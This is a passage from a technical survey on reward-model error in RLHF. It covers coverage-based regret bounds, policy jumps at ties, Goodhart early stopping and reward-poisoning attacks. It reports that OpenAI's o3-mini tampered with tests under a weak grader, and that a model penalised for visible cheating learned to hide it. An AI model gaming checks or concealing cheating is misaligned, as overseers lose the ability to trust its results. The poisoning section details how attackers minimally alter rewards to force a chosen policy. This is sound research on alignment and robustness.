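The size of an error on the data and the size of its effect on a policy are related through the coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often a policy produces its responses than the reference policy does. For a policy π and a single prompt, it is

C(π) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y),

the average under π of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy itself and larger for every other policy. A policy that always gives the same response y has a coefficient of 1/π_ref(y), which is 10 for B and 1,000 for D. If a policy produces something the reference policy never does, the coefficient is infinite.

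Let δ(y) be the absolute error of the reward model on response y. The average error that a policy encounters is Σ π(y)·δ(y). Each term can be split into two factors, π(y)/√π_ref(y) and √π_ref(y)·δ(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of such products to the square root of the sum of the squared first factors times the square root of the sum of the squared second factors. The squared first factors add up to the coverage coefficient and the squared second factors add up to the MSE, so

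average error under π ≤ √(C(π) · MSE).

With the altered reward from the four-response example, whose MSE is 0.001, the bound works out as follows.

| Policy | Coverage coefficient | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Always A | 1.67 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Always B | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D one time in ten, otherwise the reference policy | 10.99 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
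| Always D | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is exact for the policy that always answers D, because all of the error is on the one response that policy produces. No tighter bound can be derived from the coverage coefficient and the MSE alone. The bound is loose for the policy that always answers B, because an error of 0.1 on B would also give this MSE, but here B has no error.

A bound on regret follows in two steps. The optimised policy scores at least as high as the truly best policy under the reward model. It can therefore be worse under the true reward only if the model overrates the optimised policy, underrates the best one, or both. The regret is at most the sum of the two average errors:

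regret ≤ √(C(best policy) · MSE) + √(C(optimised policy) · MSE).

In the example, the two terms are 0.1 and 1, and the actual regret is 0.9. The data cover the best policy fairly well, but this does not prevent the regret, because the second term depends on the policy that optimisation produces. Optimising a faulty reward can produce a policy with a very large coefficient.

For text, the MSE needed for a guarantee can be extremely small. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the geometric mean of their probabilities under the reference policy is ½. The whole response then has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For a policy that always gives this response, the MSE would have to be about 8 × 10⁻³³ to guarantee an average error of at most 0.1. The MSE can be much larger for policies that stay varied. If a policy draws only from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses and keeps their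 relative probabilities, its coefficient is 100, and an MSE of 0.0001 gives the same guarantee.

Song and colleagues prove similar bounds using the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) instead of the average one. For DPO, they take the largest ratio that any policy can reach, and the regret is at most a constant times this ratio times √MSE. In the four-response example the ratio is 1,000, so unless the constant is small, this bound is at least 30 times the Cauchy–Schwarz bound for the policy that always answers D. Their proof compares pairs of responses, one from each policy, and the ratio enters once for each response. Comparing pairs lets the proof also work when the reward model is off by a different constant on each prompt, which comparisons can't detect.

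For RLHF with a separate reward model, Song and colleagues need only a weaker condition. If no score is larger than R′ in absolute value, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β, so the bound uses the largest ratio among policies within that limit. This can lower the bound a great deal or hardly at all. In the four-response example, with R′ = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit on the KL divergence is 4. A policy within this limit can still answer D 67% of the time, so the largest ratio falls only from 1,000 to about 670. They point out that, in general, a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large ratios. Their guarantee covers the worst policy within the limit, which may be far worse than the one that training produces.

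### A lower bound for every algorithm

A cleverer algorithm might avoid the bad term in the regret bound, for instance by refusing to trust high scores on rare responses. Huang and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any such algorithm can achieve. Fix a prompt, a reference policy and a permitted MSE, then choose any algorithm and any number C between 16 and the largest coverage coefficient that a policy can have. There are then a true reward, a reward model within the permitted MSE, and a comparison policy with a coefficient of at most C, such that the comparison policy beats the algorithm by at least

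¼ · √(C · MSE)

in expected true reward.

The proof relies on the algorithm having access only to the reference policy and the reward model. Huang and colleagues set the reward model to 0 for every response and see which policy the algorithm returns. They choose the true reward only after this, raising it on responses that the comparison policy favours and lowering it on those that the algorithm's policy favours. They scale the changes so that the MSE exactly equals the permitted value. The largest changes are on responses that are rare under the reference policy, because an error there adds little to the MSE.

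The comparison policy depends on how far the algorithm has moved from the reference policy. If the algorithm's policy has a coverage coefficient above C/8, the comparison policy is the reference policy, and the algorithm does worse than if it had kept the reference policy. If the coefficient is C/8 or less, the comparison policy is a mixture of the reference policy and the policy with the largest possible coefficient. The algorithm has then moved too little and misses a reward that the mixture collects.

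The four-response example shows both cases if its reference probabilities stay the same, every response gets the same score, the MSE is 0.001 and C is 1,000. If an algorithm returns the policy that always answers D, the proof uses a true reward that is almost exactly 1 lower than the score on D and almost unchanged elsewhere. The reference policy then beats the algorithm's policy by 1.00. This is the rare-behaviour construction in reverse, with a change to the true reward instead of the reward model. If the algorithm returns the policy that always answers B, the proof uses a true reward that is 0.99 higher than the score on D. A policy that answers D about 71% of the time then beats the algorithm's policy by 0.71. Both gaps are above the guaranteed 0.25. The algorithm cannot distinguish between these two true rewards because both are compatible with an MSE of 0.001.

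In the theorem, the true reward is chosen last, so different algorithms may fail on different true rewards. No single combination of true reward and reward model makes every algorithm fail, because for any given true reward, the algorithm that happens to give the best response has no regret. The theorem also doesn't establish how often the true rewards on which an algorithm fails occur. A developer who knows more than the MSE, for example that rare responses are usually bad, may do much better than the bound suggests.

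The reward model in the proof is also unusual because it gives every response the same score and so provides no guidance. The theorem is more about missing information than misleading scores. It shows that no method can do well in every case if the only guarantee is on the reward model's average error over the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the MSE may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's error and that their bounds may therefore be conservative.

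The framework of Huang and colleagues assumes rewards between 0 and some maximum, but the true reward in the proof can take any value, including negative ones. If rewards have a fixed range, regret can't exceed the width of that range, while ¼·√(C·MSE) can grow far beyond it when responses are long. The bound is then meaningful only where the changes to the true reward fit inside the range, as they do in the four-response example when the constant score is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second.

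### A limit on the largest error

Bounding a reward model's largest error gives a guarantee that does not depend on coverage. If the model is never off by more than e on any response, its average error is at most e under every policy, so the regret of a single decision is at most 2e, as shown earlier.

In a sequential task, the errors add up along the way. An error of at most e at every step changes a policy's return by at most

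e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).

The regret is therefore at most twice this sum, 2e/(1 − γ). For e = 0.01, that is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99. The highest possible return also grows with γ. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, it is 1/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2% of the highest possible return in both cases. If a reward model scores only a finished text, the text counts as one decision, and the regret is at most 2e however long the text is.

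The limit needs to hold only for the steps that the two policies take. Gleave and colleagues prove a version that bounds regret by the differences between the two reward functions along the paths of their optimal policies, so a large error on a state that neither policy visits doesn't matter. But developers can't use this to narrow their checks in advance, because they don't know the truly best policy and learn the optimised policy only after training.

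Checking the largest error over all possible texts is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Checking even one text takes many human comparisons. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, estimating the difference in reward between two nearly equal responses with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons of that pair.

Sampling can't replace a complete check. If developers examine a million responses from the reference policy and find none that are badly misjudged, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy produces such responses with a total probability below about three in a million. This is strong evidence about the reference policy's behaviour, but it doesn't limit how wrong the scores on the remaining responses are or how often an optimised policy will produce them. An active search for bad responses with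 high scores can prove that the largest error is big, but the largest error may still be big if the search finds none.

To extend accuracy on sampled responses to all responses, developers must assume something about how rewards on different texts are related, for example that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Song and colleagues regard accuracy on every response as unrealistic, and accuracy on the data distribution as the best that supervised learning can offer. Clipping the scores limits the largest error, e, without any data, but the limit is uninformative when the scores and the true rewards both lie between 0 and 1. It gives only e ≤ 1 and a regret of at most 2, and regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

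## Small changes that decide between nearly equal policies

If a reward model's error is tiny everywhere, optimizing it loses at most a tiny amount of true reward, but the optimal policy can still be completely different. Suppose that A in the four-response example had a true reward of 0.9, the same as B. Always answering A and always answering B would then both be optimal, and raising either response's reward by 0.001 would make it the only best answer. Neither response is rare, since the reference policy gives A 60% of the time and B 10%.

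*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an even simpler example of an agent whose reward is c·x, where x is its position. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Changing c from 2 to 1 doesn't affect the optimal policy, but changing c from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses the policy.

### Working backwards from the values

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that ties have this effect in sequential tasks generally. The proof uses action values. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

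Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and E averages over the possible next states. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest value in every state.

The values change smoothly with the reward. If two reward functions differ by at most e on every step, each policy's returns under the two differ by at most e/(1 − γ), as shown earlier. The optimal action values also differ by at most this amount.

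Even a small change in reward can switch the optimal policy to a different action. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in state s₀, and the policy takes a₁. Raising the reward of a₂ directly would make it the better action, but it would also change the value of every earlier step that can lead to s₀. Xu avoids tracking these effects by changing the values first and then deriving the reward from them.

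The proof adds a small bump of height ε to the value of a₂ in s₀ and leaves the other best actions there unchanged. In a finite environment, every other value can stay the same too. Call the new values Q_ε. Solving the Bellman equation for the reward gives

R_ε(s, a) = Q_ε(s, a) − γ · E[max Q_ε(s′, a′)].

For γ below 1, every reward function has exactly one set of optimal action values, so the optimal values for R_ε must be Q_ε. The first term on the right has changed by at most ε, and the second by at most γε, because a maximum can't change by more than the values it is taken over. The old and new reward functions therefore differ by at most (1 + γ)ε on any step.

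Under R_ε, a₂ is better than a₁ by ε, so the optimal policy switches to a₂, however small ε is. At γ = 0.9, a reward change of at most 0.019 can make a₂ better than a₁ by 0.01.

The policy still jumps if it chooses at random among tied actions. If m actions tie and the policy takes each equally often, the change raises the probability of a₂ from 1/m to 1. The total variation distance between the old and new policies, the largest difference in the probability they give to the same set of actions, is then (m − 1)/m, which is at least ½.

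Xu also proves that the optimal policy changes continuously wherever every state has a single best action under the current reward and all rewards close to it. With finitely many actions, this means that small enough reward changes leave the optimal policy unchanged. If the best action's value exceeds the second best's by at least g in every state, the policy can't change while e is below g(1 − γ)/2, since each of the two values can move by at most e/(1 − γ). For g = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, that threshold is 0.01. The threshold is zero for an exact tie and very small for a near tie.

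### What a broken tie can cost

If the starting reward is the true reward, the jump to a different optimal policy is nearly harmless. Suppose a robot chooses one of two routes and stays on it forever. The true reward is 1 per step on the left route and 0.99 on the right, so at γ = 0.9 the returns are 10 and 9.9. An altered reward that is 0.006 lower on the left and 0.006 higher on the right gives returns of 9.94 and 9.96, which makes the right route optimal. The robot's behaviour changes completely, but its regret under the true reward is only 0.1, or 1% of the best return. This is just inside the limit of 0.12 implied by the largest reward error, 0.006 per step.

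Xu argues that such jumps matter more for language models than for game-playing programs, because users read the output itself. This is a good reason to want predictable behaviour across model versions. But if users prefer one of two styles, a complete true reward would score that style higher, so the two wouldn't tie.

Losses can be large when the starting reward omits something the designers care about. For example, a program might score answers to a maths problem 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, even though the designers also want the reasoning to be sound.

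| Response | Training reward | Missing part | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answer, invented reasoning | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two responses tie under the training reward. If the developers add a bonus of 0.001 for brevity and the invented reasoning is shorter, the optimal policy always invents its reasoning and has a regret of 0.8, which is 800 times the bonus. A bonus of 0.001 for sound reasoning would reduce the regret to zero.

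Even before the brevity bonus, the training reward overrated invented reasoning by 0.8, and a policy that always invented its reasoning was optimal. The bonus only removed the better alternative from the set of optimal policies.

This reward also fits the data poorly if the data reflect what the designers want. Suppose the reference policy gives sound reasoning 50% of the time, invented reasoning 30% and a wrong answer 20%. The mean squared error is then about 0.19, compared with 0.001 for the altered reward in the four-response example, and 30% of sampled pairs contain one response with sound reasoning and one with invented reasoning. People who checked the reasoning would soon find the fault. It would persist only if the feedback never covered the reasoning, or if the people giving feedback couldn't tell sound reasoning from invented reasoning.

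Xu considers a true reward equal to the training reward plus a missing part. Xu proves that a policy that is optimal for the training reward is not optimal for the true reward if, in some state the policy reaches, an action is also optimal for the training reward but does better on the missing part than the policy's own behaviour. The result doesn't require the missing part to be small, and it doesn't bound the loss, which could be anything from negligible to severe.

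Rewards of 1 and 0 produce many ties, because every route to a correct answer earns the same reward. Learned reward models usually break such ties. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so both names are correct, but the reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

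Discriminative ability is how often a better response gets a higher score, and specificity is how often equally good responses get equal scores. When score gaps of up to 3 points were counted as ties, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25% on one prompt. A model can score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. For example, if quality comes in discrete levels and the noise in each score is always less than half the distance between levels, the noise never ranks a worse response above a better one, but it gives equally good responses different scores.

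Viswanathan and colleagues therefore propose grouping the scores into discrete levels, which brings the ties back. By Xu's analysis, grouping makes the optimal policy less determinate, but it also removes the incentive to pursue score differences that reflect no difference in quality. In a simulated task whose reward combined instruction following with an irrelevant style preference, training on the raw scores improved the style but worsened instruction following. Training on the grouped scores preserved instruction following.

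### Paying the policy to stay random

Entropy regularisation removes the jump by adding α·H to the reward at every step, where

H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

is the entropy of the policy's choice in that state. H is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The optimal policy is then unique. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/α), where Q now includes future entropy bonuses.

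Xu proves that if two reward functions differ by at most e, the total variation distance between their regularised optimal policies is at most

e / (2α(1 − γ))

in every state. The action values still differ by at most e/(1 − γ), and the exponential formula turns a difference of d in the values into a distance of at most d/(2α) between the policies. With two tied answers to one prompt and α = 0.1, raising one answer's reward by 0.01 changes its probability from 50% to 52.5%. Without the entropy bonus, the same change would raise it to 100%.

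A continuous policy can still be very sensitive to changes in reward. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a reward change of 0.002 brings the bound to 1, the largest possible distance. A larger α makes the policy less sensitive but lowers its expected reward. In the original four-response example with the true reward, α = 0.1 makes the optimal policy answer B only 88% of the time, which reduces its expected true reward from 0.9 to 0.875. The loss can be much greater when there are many possible actions. If one token out of 50,000 is better than all the others by 1, the same α gives it a probability of only 31%. Xu adds that a more random policy may produce subtly false statements more often if they score nearly as well as true ones.

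Entropy regularisation does little to protect against reward errors on rare behaviour, because the entropy bonus doesn't depend on how often a behaviour appeared in the data. Under the altered reward that gives D a score of 1, a policy with α = 0.1 answers D about 70% of the time and has an expected true reward of only 0.26.

### Evidence from language models

Xu tested the theory on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text. Xu trained it on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each kind. Two runs used the same data in the same proportions and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. A third run used the first run's reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports that both changes greatly affected performance on safety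 and human-values benchmarks outside the training distribution.

These results are consistent with a jump between nearly tied policies, but they don't establish one. Xu doesn't report the size of the change to the reward model, or how much repeated runs with identical settings would have differed. The second omission matters because Xu says elsewhere that training noise causes differences between runs. Results from two reward settings also can't distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous change. Training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, so the theorem about unregularised optimal policies doesn't apply directly.

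Xu treats the combined reward from several reward models as a weighted average with fixed weights, so changing one model by at most e changes the combined reward by at most e. The jumps still depend on ties, and the theory doesn't predict greater sensitivity from using several reward models.

Most of Xu's other evidence comes from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments. In one, a weak grader for coding tasks checked only whether the tests passed. OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. In another, Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 13.59% to 28.39%, while the share of answers that satisfied every instruction fell from 15.95% to 10.48%. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human ratings of a model's performance by 9.4 points while its actual performance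 fell by 1.8.

All three fit the account of incomplete rewards, but none of the researchers made a small, measured change to a reward and then observed a jump. In a related experiment, a penalty for visible cheating taught a model to hide its cheating, but Xu concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown. Xu also presents Aggarwal and Welleck's method for controlling the length of a model's reasoning as a useful tie-breaker. That method deducts 0.0003 points for every token above or below a target, so an answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 of the 1 point available for being correct, which isn't a small change. Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

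### Optimal policies as corners

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes these jumps geometrically. The paper represents each policy by its state-action visitations, without the factor 1 − γ, so expected return is the sum over state-action pairs of visitation times reward. The visitations of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and each corner is a policy that never randomises. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The four-response example has one state and four actions, so its policies form a tetrahedron with one corner for each response.

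A reward function gives a direction in this space, and the optimal policy is the point farthest in that direction, normally a single corner. If the direction is perpendicular to an edge or face on the far side, all the points on that edge or face are equally optimal. Turning the direction slightly then selects one of its corners, and which one depends on the way it turns.

The angle between two reward directions is one of the STARC distances. If A and B both had a true reward of 0.9, raising B's by 0.001 would turn the reward direction by about 0.05°. Raising D's reward from 0 to 1 in the original example turns it by 88.1°. Either change can move the optimal policy to a different corner, but only the second makes it much worse under the true reward.

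The geometry also explains how the true reward can rise during training and then fall. Karwowski and colleagues identify this pattern with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider steepest ascent, in which the policy always moves in the direction that increases the training reward fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the training reward itself, so the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When the probability of some action reaches zero, the policy has hit a face of the polytope and must continue along it in a new direction, which may lower the true reward.

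With the altered reward in the four-response example, steepest ascent from equal probabilities has three stretches.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | D | Altered reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.725 | 0.475 |
| C reaches zero | 23.5% | 35.3% | 0 | 41.2% | 0.894 | 0.482 |
| A reaches zero | 0 | 40% | 0 | 60% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

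The altered reward rises throughout, but by less per unit of distance on each stretch, gaining 0.54 on the first, 0.22 on the second and 0.07 on the third. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rate never increases under steepest ascent. As the rate falls, the policy's movement turns farther from the direction of the training reward, so a reward function close to the training reward is more likely to decrease.

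### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Their early-stopping rule assumes that the angle between the training reward and the true reward is at most θ. Before each stretch, it compares the gain in training reward per unit of distance with

sin θ × the length of the training reward vector,

where the length leaves out the part of the reward that can't affect the ranking of policies. Training stops when the gain is smaller. If φ is the angle between the policy's movement and the training reward, the gain equals the length times cos φ. It falls below the threshold exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90°, and then some reward function within θ of the training reward would decrease. Until that point, none of them can.

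In the example, the length is 0.536. At the correct angle of 88.1°, the rule stops training after the first stretch, at a true reward of 0.482. This prevents the fall to zero but gains only 0.007, while the best policy would gain 0.425. If the developers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.18, and the rule would also allow the second stretch, which would lower the true reward to 0.36. If they assumed 5°, the rule would never stop training, and the policy would end at D.

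As with any STARC distance, a good fit to the data puts no useful limit on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or by consulting experts who can judge the true reward.

They tested the rule in grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments. They generated each true reward and mixed it with another random reward to make the training reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and early stopping prevented every fall. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens with reward models trained on human comparisons.

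Stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In the random environments, the average loss was about 10%, but the median was close to 0.1%. In the cliff environment, a grid world where the agent can slip over an edge, the average and the median were both above 40%. The stopping rule halts as soon as a single plausible reward could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

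Karwowski and colleagues also propose pausing training at the stopping point, obtaining a more accurate estimate of the true reward with a smaller bound on the angle, and then continuing. They prove that this procedure reaches the optimal policy for the true reward if the bound shrinks towards zero. In the four-response example, new comparisons of the policy's own answers would expose the error quickly, because D makes up 41% of those answers by the time the rule stops training.

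## Finding the smallest change that makes a chosen policy optimal

Research on reward poisoning starts from a target policy, whereas the previous sections started from a change to the reward function. An attacker picks the policy and looks for the reward function closest to the original under which that policy beats every alternative by a given margin. The size of this smallest change also matters for accidental errors, because a smaller error can't make the target policy win by that margin.

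### The optimisation problem

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) posed the problem for a learner that works from a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each state and action, estimates the transition probabilities, and computes the policy that is optimal under these estimates. The attacker can change only the recorded rewards.

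Let R be the original reward function and π† the target policy. The attacker chooses a new reward function R′ to

minimise ‖R′ − R‖

subject to Q′(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s).

The double bars stand for some measure of the size of the change, and ε is a positive margin that rules out ties. The action values Q′ satisfy

Q′(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ · E[Q′(s′, π†(s′))].

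A normal Bellman equation has a maximum over the next actions. Ma and colleagues can replace this maximum with the value of the target policy's action because the constraints already make that action the best one. All the constraints are then linear, and standard software can find the smallest change exactly.

Changing the rewards is enough to make any deterministic policy optimal, though the change may be large. If the target policy's action has a value of ε in every state and all other actions have a value of 0, solving the Bellman equation for the rewards, as Xu later did to break ties, gives (1 − γ)ε for the target policy's actions and −γε for all others.

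The smallest example that Ma and colleagues give has two states. In each one the agent can stay, for a reward of 1, or move to the other state, for a reward of 0, so the best policy always stays. The smallest Euclidean change that makes always moving the best policy, with a margin of 1, swaps the rewards. All four change by 1, so the change has size √4 = 2, which is larger than the size of the original rewards, √2. Half of the change is due to the margin, since changes of 0.5 would produce a tie. Ma and colleagues also applied potential shaping to this example. It lowered all four rewards by 1, which is also a change of size 2, but staying remained the best policy.

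### Why one-state differences are enough

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) require the target policy's average reward per step to exceed that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε. With 100 states and two actions, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the 100 that differ from the target in a single state.

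The difference in performance between two policies is a sum over the states where they differ. Suppose the target policy outperforms every policy that differs from it in one state. Then departing from its action for one step never improves performance in any state. A policy that departs in several states falls short by the sum of such losses, so the target policy outperforms it too.

The margin, too, only needs to be checked against policies that differ from the target in one state. If a rival policy differs from the target in five states, the target's lead over it is a weighted sum of what the rival would gain by adopting the target's action in each of those states. Since the lead is positive, at least one of these switches improves the rival. Repeating this argument after each improving switch leads to a policy that differs from the target in only one state and performs better than the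 original rival. So no rival performs better than the best policy that differs from the target in one state.

This requires every policy to keep visiting every state, which Rakhsha and colleagues assume. Otherwise, two policies could differ only in a state that neither reaches, and every reward function would give them the same score. With the shorter list of constraints, Rakhsha and colleagues solved a 100-state problem in less than a second.

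### What sets the cost

The cost depends mainly on how bad the target policy is to begin with. Let G be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best other action beats the target policy's action under the original rewards, plus ε. If the attacker wants to keep the largest change to any reward as small as possible, Ma and colleagues prove that this largest change lies between

(1 − γ)G/2 and (1 + γ)G/2.

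For a single decision, where γ has no effect, both limits are G/2, because the attacker can lower one reward and raise the other by half the gap each. At γ = 0.9, the limits are 0.05G and 0.95G. The lower limit is small because changes at many steps can add up.

Rakhsha and colleagues bound the size of the smallest change needed when policies are judged by average reward per step. For each state and action, they consider the policy that takes that action in that state and otherwise follows the target policy. They take the amount by which this policy's average reward exceeds the target's, add a margin ε, and divide by the share of time the policy spends in that state. For example, if the policy is better by 0.01 per step and spends a tenth of its time in the state, the action's reward must fall by 0.1, before any margin, if nothing else changes. Lowering every rival action's reward this way,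 without changing the rewards of the target policy's own actions, always makes the target policy optimal. This gives an upper bound, but adjusting the rewards of both the rival actions and the target policy's actions usually requires a smaller overall change.

Some of the changes in the experiments were small relative to the original rewards. Ma and colleagues simulated a vehicle that learned from 400 records to drive to one point, and changed the rewards so that it drove to another. The Euclidean size of the change was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, or about 0.04 against 5.6 per record. In a grid world, a change of size 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards, was enough to send an agent to a more distant goal. These comparisons somewhat overstate how small the changes are, because adding a constant to every reward can make the original rewards much larger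 without making the policy any harder to change. The gap G is a better basis for comparison because such constants don't affect it.

### Four responses and four ways to measure a change

In the four-response example, the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 0.7, 0.9, 0.3 and 0. Suppose the attacker wants D to tie for best.

The cheapest Euclidean change brings D up to some level x and brings every response above x down to it. The sum of the squared changes is smallest when the amount added to D equals the total taken from A and B:

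x = (0.9 − x) + (0.7 − x).

This gives x = 0.533. The size of the change is √(0.533² + 0.367² + 0.167²), or about 0.67.

The result is very different if each squared change is weighted by the response's probability in the data. D has a probability of 0.001 and B one of 0.1, so the balance becomes

0.001 · x = 0.1 · (0.9 − x),

and x = 0.891. Nearly all of the change falls on D, A stays as it was, and the root-mean-square change is about 0.028. If all four responses had equal weight, the smallest root-mean-square change would be 0.33.

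| Measure to minimise | A | B | C | D | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Euclidean | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.3 | 0.533 | 0.67 |
| Largest change | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Root mean square, weighted by the data | 0.7 | 0.891 | 0.3 | 0.891 | 0.028 |

The measure also determines which wrong policy can be made optimal with the smallest reward change. The next table gives the size of the smallest change that makes each of the other responses tie with the best.

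| Response | Regret of always giving it | Euclidean cost | Data-weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.059 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.028 |

The Euclidean size of the change needed to make a response optimal rises with that response's regret, so a small change can make only a fairly good response optimal. The data-weighted measure is smallest for the worst response, D, at half its value for A. This restates the argument from rarity as the solution to an optimisation problem. An upper limit on the Euclidean size of the change would protect against D better than against A, while a good fit to the data protects better against A.

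Papers on reward poisoning measure the size of a reward change in two ways. Rakhsha and colleagues count each state-action pair once, while Ma and colleagues count each record, so changing the average reward of a pair that appears 600 times counts as a larger change than doing the same to a pair that appears once. Their Euclidean measure is the data-weighted root-mean-square change multiplied by the square root of the number of records. A reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution also weights each pair by how often it appears.

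### When small changes cannot work

Limiting the size of each reward change gives some protection. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and adjusts one entry after every step. The attacker can raise or lower each reward by up to b, choosing the amount after seeing the learner's current table.

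Let g be the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions across all states, and let G now exclude the margin. If b is below (1 − γ)g/2, the learner eventually finds the true optimal policy. A fixed change to the reward below the same threshold can't affect the optimal policy, but here the guarantee holds even though the attacker keeps adapting. If b is below (1 − γ)G/2, the attacker can't maintain the target policy, although the learner may not settle on the optimal policy either. If b is above (1 + γ)G/2, an attack succeeds.

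For a single decision, the last two thresholds are equal. Making D the best response requires changes above 0.45, as in the table. But at γ = 0.9, the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one. Zhang and colleagues calculated both for a chain of five states in which the attacker wants the agent to walk away from its goal and into a wall. The lower threshold was 0.0069 and the upper one 0.132. Attacks with a limit of 0.1 succeeded, so the upper threshold isn't tight. An agent's designers could therefore rely only on the lower one. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions, which raises all the thresholds.

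An attacker might instead want to minimize the total change over a long training run. Suppose the attacker lowers the rewards of all actions except the target policy's. A learner that improves over time takes the penalized actions less and less often, so the attacker intervenes less often too. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the average change per step then falls towards zero. This measure also weights changes by the data, because a change adds to the total only when the learner takes an action it affects.

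The trick can fail if rewards for different actions depend on shared features. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when an attack is possible in linear decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. A process is attackable, in the paper's sense, if the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The attack has to work against every learner whose average regret shrinks to zero.

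Their test looks for new feature weights that

- make the target policy's action better than every other action by at least ε in each state that the target policy visits,
- leave the rewards of the target policy's own actions unchanged, and
- stay within a fixed limit on their overall size.

The process is attackable exactly when the largest possible ε is above zero.

The three-response example from Song and colleagues shows how this can fail. Its features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), so the second response's reward is always the average of the other two. It can equal both of them but never exceed both, so the largest ε is zero, and no attack of this kind can force the second response with a small change. The first and third responses are easy to force. But in the four-response example, every response has its own adjustable reward, so the attacker can change D alone.

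"Not attackable" means only that at least one learner with shrinking regret withstands the attack, and others may not. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also apply their test to Zhang and colleagues' setting and obtain a largest ε that is positive only if b exceeds the upper threshold. This result would make that threshold an exact boundary, which is hard to reconcile with the successful attacks at 0.1.

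Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control tasks, for which a neural network first learned features that make the task approximately linear. When the condition predicted success, the learner adopted the target policy in 97% to 100% of cases. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. However, the predictions apply only to the learned features. Retraining the features could turn a robust version of a task into a vulnerable one, and the researchers offer no guarantee for the original tasks.

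### Teaching an agent to avoid certain actions

Designers can use the same mathematics to improve an agent's behaviour. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) considers a designer who wants an agent to avoid forbidden actions, such as walking along the edge of a cliff, but accepts any permitted policy. The designer looks for a small change to the reward that ensures every nearly optimal policy is permitted and still earns a high reward under the original function.

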